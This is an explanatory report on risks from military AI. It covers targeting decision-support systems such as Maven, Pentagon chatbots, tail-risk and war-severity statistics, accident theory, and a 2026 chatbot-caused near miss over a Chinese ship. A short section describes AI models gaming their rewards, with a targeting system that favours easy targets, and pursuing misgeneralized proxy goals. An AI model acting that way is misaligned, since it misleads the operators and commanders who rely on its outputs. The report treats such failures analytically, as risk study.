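# Tail risks from military AI and whether advanced AI can be controlled once deployed

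## How armed forces use advanced AI

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, plan operations, propose targets, guide weapons and handle paperwork. By the 1990s the US military was using an AI program to plan the movement of troops and supplies, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group. In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used neural networks to pick out possible targets in surveillance data. Frontier models are a newer development. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

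Most mistakes by military AI systems would do limited harm, but a few could contribute to a war between major powers, the use of a nuclear weapon or mass death. Good performance in routine use gives little assurance against those few. How seriously to take the danger depends first on what the software is allowed to do without human involvement.

### Four classes of system

A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets or courses of action to a person, who decides what to do and authorises any use of force. The best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven. The data-analytics company Palantir builds it for the Department of Defense. The system combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Users can find targets, compare possible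 responses and follow the results in one program, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

Staff use general chatbots to answer questions and draft text. The department offers these chatbots through a portal, GenAI.mil. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, slide presentations and award packages among the tasks, and Hale's (2026) *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* adds reports to Congress. A person writes the request, reads the answer and decides whether to pass it on. The stakes look low, but the source of a wrong figure in a memo can be hard to trace once an officer has copied it into a briefing.

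An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that selects and attacks targets without further human input once activated. States have not agreed on a more exact definition. In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross found no clear technical line between "automated" and "autonomous" systems, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* recounts. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions from the international debate. The American one covers any system that can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force and no further intervention by an operator. Critics object that this includes naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another covers only a system that expands its own abilities beyond human expectations with no human involvement. That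 excludes most of the systems armies have or will soon have, so a government could support a ban under this definition and give up almost nothing.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer to judge systems by their behaviour. They ask whether a system depends on machine learning in ways that bring risks such as misidentified targets, and whether it contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. By that test, Maven belongs in the same category as an armed drone. Current US policy treats them differently because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons excludes decision-support systems such as Maven.

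In Ukraine, a human selects the target for the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone, which can then complete the attack by itself, including the final strike. Transformer, writing during the dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic in early 2026, found no fully autonomous weapon in service, meaning one with no human involvement at any stage. But the human role can change with a weapon's settings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that one loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into its target) may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attack depending on the mission.

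The remaining class is agents for cyber operations. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. It might scan a network, run a command, read the result and choose the next command. A person sets the task and the permissions and can insist on approving risky steps, but the agent otherwise works alone. There is little public evidence of military use. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the department's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His claim is only about saved labour, so it doesn't show whether armed forces let agents attack other people's networks, or at which step an officer would have to agree.

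### One target, from sensor data to approval

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, follows an imaginary target through a decision-support system built on frontier models. First, intelligence analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. The system's agents then compare intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles at one site, and social media posts in which people nearby mention unusual military traffic. Any one of these might mean little, but together they put the site on a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources behind the entry, and an estimate of collateral damage (the likely harm to civilians and civilian buildings).

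A targeting analyst picks the site and asks for strike options. The system matches available aircraft or launchers with munitions to keep the risk to civilians and friendly troops low. New intelligence then shows that the target is getting ready to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The munition those forces carry has a larger blast radius, so the system revises its damage estimate. The targeting officer, the commander with authority to strike and a military lawyer must weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes, and the forces fire only if the commander approves.

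People set the search, choose from the list, narrow the options and give or refuse approval. But nothing in the sequence requires any of them to go back to the raw messages and images, and a site that the software never listed does not come up for decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's main complaint is that the system has shaped the choice before the human reaches it. If the software mistook a civilian bus depot for a military vehicle park, the lawyer would see a confidence level and a damage estimate that both rest on that mistake, and might take one as support for the other.

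The software may also catch what a tired analyst would miss. The Belfer Center describes warning systems that look for passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they find them. Determining whether a given system prevents more errors than it introduces would require error rates from real operations.

### Trained models and how they go wrong

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that seeks out radars. Its tracking functions are simple and its behaviour is predictable. If such a weapon picks the wrong radar, an engineer can look for the faulty rule and rewrite it.

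Developers train a model by giving it a very large number of examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs score well. The result may work far better than anything a programmer could have written by hand, but it contains no readable rules to inspect. How well it works also depends on the examples. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They call this brittleness, a sharp fall in performance when conditions differ from the training data, sometimes in ways a human would think irrelevant. Performance can also drift after deployment as the world changes.

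*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts older military models, which did one job and stayed fixed, with generative models, which produce text or images, do many jobs and change often. Generative models also have their own fault, hallucination, which is fluent, confident output with no basis in fact. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, so when it lacks a fact it needs, it may well produce a likely-sounding answer instead. The paper cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and made up answers about things that do not exist up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark used questions meant to expose hallucination, and the models it tested now have successors, so these figures are not Maven's error rate.

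One way to reduce invented answers is to have the model look things up. BGR reports that the Gemini version on GenAI.mil checks its answers against stored Google search results, though some service members worry that those results could introduce bad data. Invented answers are a greater problem in targeting, because a made-up coordinate looks as precise as a real one. Kane and Chaudhry fear that operators will defer too much to articulate, precise recommendations.

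A misaligned model pursues something other than what its operators intended. This differs from hallucination, in which a model gets a fact wrong, because a misaligned model may have every fact right. The two main causes of misalignment both arise during training, when developers commonly use a reward, a score that rises when the model does what they want.

Specification gaming starts from a reward that does not quite match the aim. If overseers reward a targeting system for each target that analysts later confirm, a system that fills its list with parked trucks, which are easy to confirm, will outscore one that looks for a hidden command post, which is hard to confirm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a case like this, in which the system comes to favour easy, low-value targets over important ones.

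Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. The model learns to pursue a proxy that accompanied the real goal throughout training, and it keeps pursuing the proxy when the two no longer occur together. Suppose every missile launcher in the training data stood next to a certain kind of support truck. A system that learned to hunt the trucks would score perfectly, and its training record would look the same as that of a system that had learned to hunt launchers. If the enemy then parked the trucks elsewhere, the system would keep hunting them just as skillfully. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that is rewarded for decisions consistent with existing doctrine and then does badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. That case is close to specification gaming, since agreement with doctrine was only ever a stand-in for good decisions.

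Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have observed faults of these kinds in experiments with frontier models. The military versions illustrate what could happen and do not describe known incidents.

### What is in use in late 2026

The Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it at the end of August 2026, and the department has offered access to 3 million military and civilian workers, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026). On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used it more or less daily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. A day later, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI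 officer, said it had up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. These counts conflict, because the number of weekly users cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform. Mazol's 1.7 million is the safer figure because it fits better with Hale's figure of 1.5 million in June.

Either way, use has grown steeply, since both officials say about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the platform launched. Staff are also using it for more than chat, and by April they had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. Much of this follows from a January 2026 strategy that requires rapid adoption.

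Maven has grown too, from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Mazol in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, drove much of the demand. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley credits it with helping US forces strike 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. That average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had drawn up at least part of the list beforehand.

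Unlike those official statements, the account of Claude's part in the war comes from press reports and unnamed sources. The Washington Post reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Citing two people familiar with the system, it also reported, as News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays, that Maven with Claude inside it had suggested hundreds of possible targets during the preparations, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. This seems to combine the two figures, and the claim of hundreds of suggested targets is better supported. According to A News, the system also analysed the results of strikes, so the same software could be used to help propose a target and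 then to help assess whether the strike had worked. At the time, the government was formally parting with Anthropic over limits on military use. Court filings in June disclosed that a government version of Grok had also worked inside Maven during the war.

Officials insist that people made the decisions. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster" (quoted in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*). Former officials who spoke to O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) were less comfortable, saying that the systems largely did their jobs but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The published totals don't show who is right, because they count strikes but not the proposed targets that reviewers rejected. Outsiders may also find it harder to know whom to ask,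 since the department would not confirm in late November who was directing the Maven program, Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

The evidence for other countries is mostly second-hand. The Belfer Center reports that Ukraine used a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped it aim long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, which draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to support targeting. The public examples from China are further from combat use. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose public data runs only to 2024, list ChatBIT,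 a command tool of the Chinese armed forces, as a demonstration.

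## What makes a risk a tail risk

A tail risk is the chance of an outcome that is unlikely in any single use but so severe that it accounts for most of the expected harm. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, where extreme outcomes lie under the thin end of the curve. The expected harm from such an outcome is its probability per use multiplied by the number of uses and by its severity.

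A very rare outcome can account for most of the deaths expected from a system, as an invented example shows. Suppose commanders consult a decision-support system 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year. One use in 10,000 leads to a strike on a misidentified target, killing 20 people on average. That makes about 37 wrongful strikes and 730 deaths a year. One use in 100 million contributes to a war that kills 10 million people. That makes 0.00365 expected wars and 36,500 expected deaths a year, fifty times the toll of the wrongful strikes. Even so, there is an 86 percent chance that forty years would pass without such a war.

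Misidentified targets are the more ordinary risk, and they are easier to learn from. Investigators can count 37 wrongful strikes a year, compare units and check whether a software update reduced the number. They can't do that with a war that has not happened. Whether the war accounts for more expected deaths than the strikes depends on the numbers assumed. If it killed 100,000 people instead of 10 million, it would add only 365 expected deaths a year, half the toll of the wrongful strikes.

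Researchers define the threshold for a catastrophe slightly differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes it as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets it at a minimum of one million deaths across several regions, within a period of minutes to several years. By that test, Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons alone will cause a global catastrophe soon. They discuss Anthony Aguirre's estimate that small armed drones at $100 each could kill 100,000 people for $40 million, if half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost. At that rate, killing a million people would take two million drones, but a 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones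 at about 2,000 over the following decade. That forecast predates the mass use of small drones in Ukraine, so the supply argument has weakened. Their other argument, that states already own weapons at least as destructive, has held up better.

Maas and colleagues see far more danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons, since a single warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people. A program that fires no weapons may therefore carry a larger tail risk than an armed drone if its output reaches the people who make decisions about nuclear forces.

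### From one use to a decade of use

Let p be the probability that one use causes a serious failure, such as a false report that an enemy has launched missiles. The probability that one use goes well is then 1 − p. If the uses are independent of each other, the probability that n uses in a row all go well is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one failure is what remains:

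1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n independent trials has probability p of failure, the expected number of failures is pn. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pn), which is easier to calculate.

Most serious failures do not end in catastrophe, because a barrier stops them. A barrier is any human or technical check that can keep a failure from growing, such as an officer telephoning the radar station before believing its report. In the table below, p is 1 in 100,000, there are still 1,000 uses a day, and one serious failure in 1,000 passes every barrier. One use in 100 million therefore ends in catastrophe, as in the earlier example. All the inputs are illustrative and do not describe a real system.

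| Period | Uses | Expected serious failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| One year | 365,000 | 3.65 | 97% | 0.36% |
| Ten years | 3,650,000 | 36.5 | almost 100% | 3.6% |

At the assumed workload, a system that avoids serious failure 99.999 percent of the time will almost certainly have one within a year. That workload is plausible, since US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran and planners presumably looked at more than that. If an armed force uses the system twice as often, the expected number of failures also doubles, unless accuracy improves to match.

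The result depends heavily on how many failures get through the barriers. If one failure in 100 got through instead of one in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe over a decade would be 31 percent. If only one in a million did, it would be about 0.004 percent. Nobody knows which rate is closest to that of a real command system. The barriers also may not fail independently, since in a system accident several small failures interact in ways that nobody expected. The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant, because an enemy has good reason to create the unfamiliar conditions in which a trained model becomes brittle.

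### Failures that come all at once

It is fair to assume that worn cables and tired operators fail independently, but this is a poor assumption for copies of the same AI model because every copy has the same faults. When many units fail at the same time because they share a flaw, engineers call this a common-cause failure.

If each of 100 drones fails on one day in 1,000, there are on average 0.1 failures a day, whatever the cause. If the drones fail independently, exactly one fails on about one day in eleven, and five or more fail on the same day about once in 40,000 years. The probability that all 100 fail on a given day is (1/1,000)^100, or 1 in 10^300.

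Now suppose that all 100 drones run the same model and fail only when they meet one trigger, such as a decoy that the model mistakes for a friendly vehicle. The trigger turns up on one day in 1,000 and affects every drone. The average is still 0.1 failures a day, but all 100 now fail together about once every three years. A commander who could absorb the loss of one drone may have no plan for losing all of them during a battle.

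The drones with the shared flaw would also look better in a short trial. Over 30 days, drones that fail independently have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure for engineers to study, compared with 3 percent for the drones with the shared flaw.

Even a small proportion of shared failures changes the result. If 1 percent of each drone's failures came from the shared trigger and the rest were independent, all 100 would fail together about once in 274 years, a chance of roughly 0.4 percent a year. Almost all the risk of total failure would come from a trigger so rare that it would appear in few maintenance logs.

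GenAI.mil, for example, offers the same few models to 3 million people, so a fault in a new version could reach thousands of offices on the same morning. Engineers who find a flaw in shared software after one bad case can repair every copy at once, whereas retraining thousands of analysts takes months. But that helps only if the first bad case comes early and without many others at the same time. Running several different models helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs, and models trained on much the same public text may fail on the same ones.

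### The sizes of wars

The examples above assumed 10 million deaths in every catastrophic war, but real wars vary too much in size for a single figure to represent them. In the Correlates of War, a standard data set on conflict, the median interstate war since 1823 had 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War had 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pioneer of weather forecasting and a pacifist, found a pattern in these sizes in the middle of the twentieth century. He argued that the probability of a war with x deaths follows a power law,

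Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α), for all x above some minimum,

where α is a constant greater than 1 that sets how fast large wars thin out. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. The rule fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α at about 1.53. For wars above a given size, the share that grow at least ten times larger is then 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3. So roughly three in ten of the wars that pass 10,000 battle deaths also pass 100,000, and three in ten of those pass a million.

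Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and everyday experience is a bad guide to it. Clauset imagines a United States in which heights follow a power law but keep their real average of 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured people at random would find long runs of tiny ones and confidently misjudge the average. When α is below 2, the distribution has no finite average, so the next war can be large enough to greatly change the average a historian has calculated, however many wars it includes.

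Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a similar result in a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the first century, each with more than 3,000 casualties, civilians included. The average seemed to be infinite. Since no war can kill more people than are alive, they recalculated it with the world's population as an upper limit. After they scaled past casualties up to today's population, the recalculated average was 1.9 to 2.9 times the average of the recorded conflicts, depending on the minimum size of conflict they included. The recorded average is too low because history so far includes too few of the very largest wars. Their data are rough, and they note that the usual figure of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may be ten times too high. But when they randomly deleted up to a tenth of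 the larger conflicts in each of 100,000 trials, the tail remained heavy in more than 99 percent of them.

Most large wars do not start out large. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, used yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008 to calculate the factor by which fighting grew or shrank each year. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, while wars between states kept a persistent risk of further escalation. Simulated wars with no escalation never grew large enough to match the historical record. The evidence on interstate wars is thin, with only 22 in the sample, and yearly totals don't show changes within a week. Still, if the size of a war depends mostly on what happens after it starts, a software failure that causes only a border skirmish has some chance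 of leading to a catastrophe.

Scholars disagree about whether large wars have become rarer. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, concluded that their likelihood had not changed in 200 years. There were only five large interstate wars (those with more than about 26,600 battle deaths) between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. But when he simulated histories by keeping the wars' starting dates and drawing their sizes at random from the historical record, about 62 percent had a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. He estimates that the quiet would have to last about another century to rule out luck. He also says there have been too few large wars to rule out a modest real improvement.

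Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, found such an improvement in the same data set. They modelled wars of every size, not only the largest, and estimated when the pattern most probably changed. Their best estimate was 1950, though Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object to the data set. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, it counts a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. That makes the past look too peaceful and hides any later decline. Using a broader list of 252 conventional wars, they found a large fall in the rate of new wars after 1950.

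The broader list seems the better evidence, so conventional war probably has declined. The tail is still heavy, as both sides accept. Spagat and colleagues quote Steven Pinker, the best-known proponent of the view that war has declined, who thinks a war with 100 million deaths is extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". They also credit much of the decline to the Korean War, after which American and Soviet leaders learned to keep their conflicts limited. If they are right, the long peace has depended on the judgment of leaders and their staffs in a crisis, and decision-support systems now influence that judgment. The war statistics show how bad a war can get, but not how likely software is to help start one.

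### Estimating what has never happened

No war has begun because of an AI failure, so a sceptic can say that any probability for one is invented. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) accepts much of this objection. It starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and a deeper uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. A regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver at least knows what liver damage looks like. Carpenter and colleagues think that nobody can even list all the possible events for frontier AI.

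Leaving an event out of a risk estimate has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Carpenter and colleagues warn of what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Some conclusions hold whatever the unknown probability is. In the exposure formula, halving the number of uses roughly halves a small risk, and so does adding a barrier that stops half of the failures that now get through. A planner can compare those two measures by cost without knowing whether the risk is 3 percent or 0.003 percent a decade, but would need to know that to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

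To get at the size of the risk, Carpenter and colleagues propose combining scenario writing with the methods of insurance underwriters. They begin with a standard insurance model in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events by time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of events times the average loss per event.

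Carpenter and colleagues model their scenarios on American terrorism insurance. In 2024, the government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the southwest. No such attack had taken place. Under the proposal, an agency would write AI scenarios in similar detail, and the suggested categories include military escalation. A separate group of underwriters would then estimate each scenario's probability over a set period and the loss if it happened. The agency would add these estimates to those for events that have already occurred, publish the result and write the next scenario. The writers and underwriters would work independently, which should reduce the risk that a gripping story inflates the probability estimate.

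Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst underestimates losses by ignoring scenarios. If an imagined event has a rate λ and an average loss ξ, and the analyst notices it only with probability π, the estimate will on average be too low by (1 − π)λξ. The algebra is sound, but it helps only if the underwriters' figures for λ and ξ are roughly right, which is disputed. Carpenter and colleagues admit that estimated losses cannot be checked without a real catastrophe. Their model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so mistakes widen the range of estimates but leave its middle correct. However, experts who have all read the same scenario could easily err in the same direction. The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers estimated the losses from the attack but not its probability.

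Military AI poses a further difficulty, because a government is unlikely to publish a detailed account of how its nuclear command might fail. A classified account could still be useful, mainly because officials would have to write down which barrier they expect to stop each failure. Any estimate of the overall risk in that account would deserve much less trust.

### Tiny probabilities and human error

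A tail risk deserves priority only when repeated use makes its probability appreciable, and that has to be argued in each case. Another objection is that a large enough disaster can justify any precaution, however unlikely the disaster is. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a version of this under the name "hyperanxiety", in which a regulator greatly overestimates a catastrophe and so bans or delays useful AI. The worry is reasonable, but deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the expected toll is small when the probability is tiny enough. If one use in a million billion led to a war that killed all eight billion people, 365,000 uses a year would add about three expected deaths a year, compared with 730 from the wrongful strikes in the earlier example.

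Precautions have tail risks too. An armed force that refuses a better warning system may miss a real attack, or mistake a flock of birds for one. The proper comparison is between the total risk with the system and the total risk without it, including the mistakes people make unaided.

Defenders of military AI have a strong case here. Human decisions led to every war in Richardson's data. If the historical pattern continues, Clauset puts the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War at 43 percent over the next hundred years. Software that lowered or raised the yearly rate of such wars by a tenth would change that chance to about 40 or 46 percent, respectively. Such a war would cause more than 16 million battle deaths, so it is worth great effort to achieve the decrease or prevent the increase.

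Software that makes fewer mistakes per decision than a person is not necessarily safer. Suppose a team of analysts completes 100 assessments a day and makes a serious error in one of every 10,000, or 3.65 a year. Software that is ten times as accurate but produces ten times as many assessments will also make 3.65 serious errors a year. If headquarters across a whole theatre use the same model, many of them may also make the same error on the same day, with no neighbouring staff reaching a different assessment that could reveal the mistake. People with common training and doctrine share errors too, so the difference is one of degree. To measure that difference, an armed force would have to record which mistakes its staffs and its software make on the same cases, as well as how many each makes overall.

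## How a small failure can become a catastrophe

The earlier calculation rests on the assumption that one serious failure in 1,000 gets past every barrier. The true share depends on what happens after the first mistake, especially whether anyone notices it and how long they have to act before it spreads. Sociologists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly using nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers as examples.

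### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The valve's light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators thought it had closed. They also wrongly believed that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers could have dealt with any one of these faults on its own, but nobody had planned for all of them together.

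In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced the growth of small failures into catastrophes to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not intend and the operators cannot quickly understand. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault shows up where it occurs and holds up the next station. The other is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little chance to pause or substitute something else. A university is loosely coupled, since it can postpone a lecture or find another lecturer.

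Perrow argued that in an interactively complex system, small failures will sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw, and operators will at first misread what is happening. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble will spread before they work it out. He concluded that such a system will have a serious accident sooner or later, however good its staff. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are common.

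Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because every alarm or backup adds connections that can themselves fail, and managers may respond to a new safeguard by running the system faster. He also argued that people running a complex system need the freedom to improvise on the spot, while those running a tightly coupled one need to be drilled to follow a central plan. He thought no organisation could fully manage both, and he wanted nuclear power and nuclear weapons abandoned.

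Perrow's theory is hard to test. He placed technologies on his chart by judgment, without a measure of complexity or coupling, and almost any system can look complex after an accident. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, also disputes Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, the theory's founding example. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not learn of it. If Hopkins is right, better management could have prevented the accident.

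### The high-reliability reply

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. On an aircraft carrier, young crews land jets about a minute apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs, yet serious accidents are rare. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior. In quiet periods the crew followed the formal hierarchy, but under pressure authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, which let the ship combine the central and local control that Perrow thought were in conflict.

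According to high-reliability theory, organizations stay safe when their leaders will pay for safety, their checks overlap, their staff train constantly and they habitually learn from small errors.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. If the archives nonetheless contained many near-disasters, the absence of accidental war would be weaker evidence of good organisation.

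On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills at that level of alert, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

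Another of Sagan's cases supports Perrow's suspicion of backups. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule air base, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, or if a bomb had gone off, commanders in America would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber that was there to check on it, and might well have concluded that an attack had begun.

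Sagan judged that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the military often learned little from its close calls, because units feared blame and secrecy kept reports from being shared. La Porte and Rochlin answered that their group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident, and had wanted to explain how some organisations perform so well. Part of the dispute is about whether to count a near miss as a failure, because several barriers failed, or as a success, because the last one held. Sagan seems right about Volk Field at least, since no procedure called for an officer to stop the aircraft with a car.

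The theories lead to different expectations about military AI. A decision-support system that merges many streams of data adds interactive complexity, because a single error can reach a commander as several facts that seem to agree. Faster targeting tightens the coupling. Perrow would expect surprising new combinations of faults to keep appearing after engineers fix the known ones. He would want slack in the schedule and separation between systems, and would expect little from a second model that checks the first.

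The Berkeley group would expect serious failures to decline in units that train hard with the software, report their near misses and let junior staff stop an operation. This is plausible for some uses, but learning from mistakes is easier on an aircraft carrier. A deck crew sees within seconds whether a landing went well, and the aircraft changes little from year to year. An analyst using AI may never learn that a recommendation was wrong, and the supplier may replace the model within months. If armed forces kept incident reports over many years and let outsiders study them, the reports would help show which theory fits.

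### A Chinese ship in the spring of 2026

The best-documented near miss involving a chatbot so far comes from the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

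The trouble began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave this material to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. A safeguard could have made the chatbot return "unknown" when the evidence was thin, or show which intercept supported which claim, but the chatbot either had no such safeguard or had one that failed.

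The analyst was the next safeguard and could have compared the answer with the original intelligence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst missed the error, but TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* treats what the analyst knew as unclear.

Next, the analyst had AI rewrite the answer in the layout of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. A reviewer should have caught the mistake before release. No public account mentions a reviewer, and TechRadar notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through, so review either failed or did not happen. The new format also did some harm, because decision-makers are used to relying on documents in that form, whereas they might have questioned a chatbot's answer.

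Commanders could still have asked for independent confirmation before acting, but they treated the report as accurate. They apparently did not know that a machine had supplied its central claim, so this was not simply automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. By then, boarding teams were getting ready and military aircraft were in the air.

Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence again, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the boarding. The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive. None of the public accounts explains why the officials looked again. If a rule required the second look, the same check should work next time, but if someone had a hunch, it may not.

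Events never reached the later barriers. The Chinese crew might have let the Americans aboard, the search might have revealed the mistake, and the two governments might have settled the matter by phone.

#### How much the account can support

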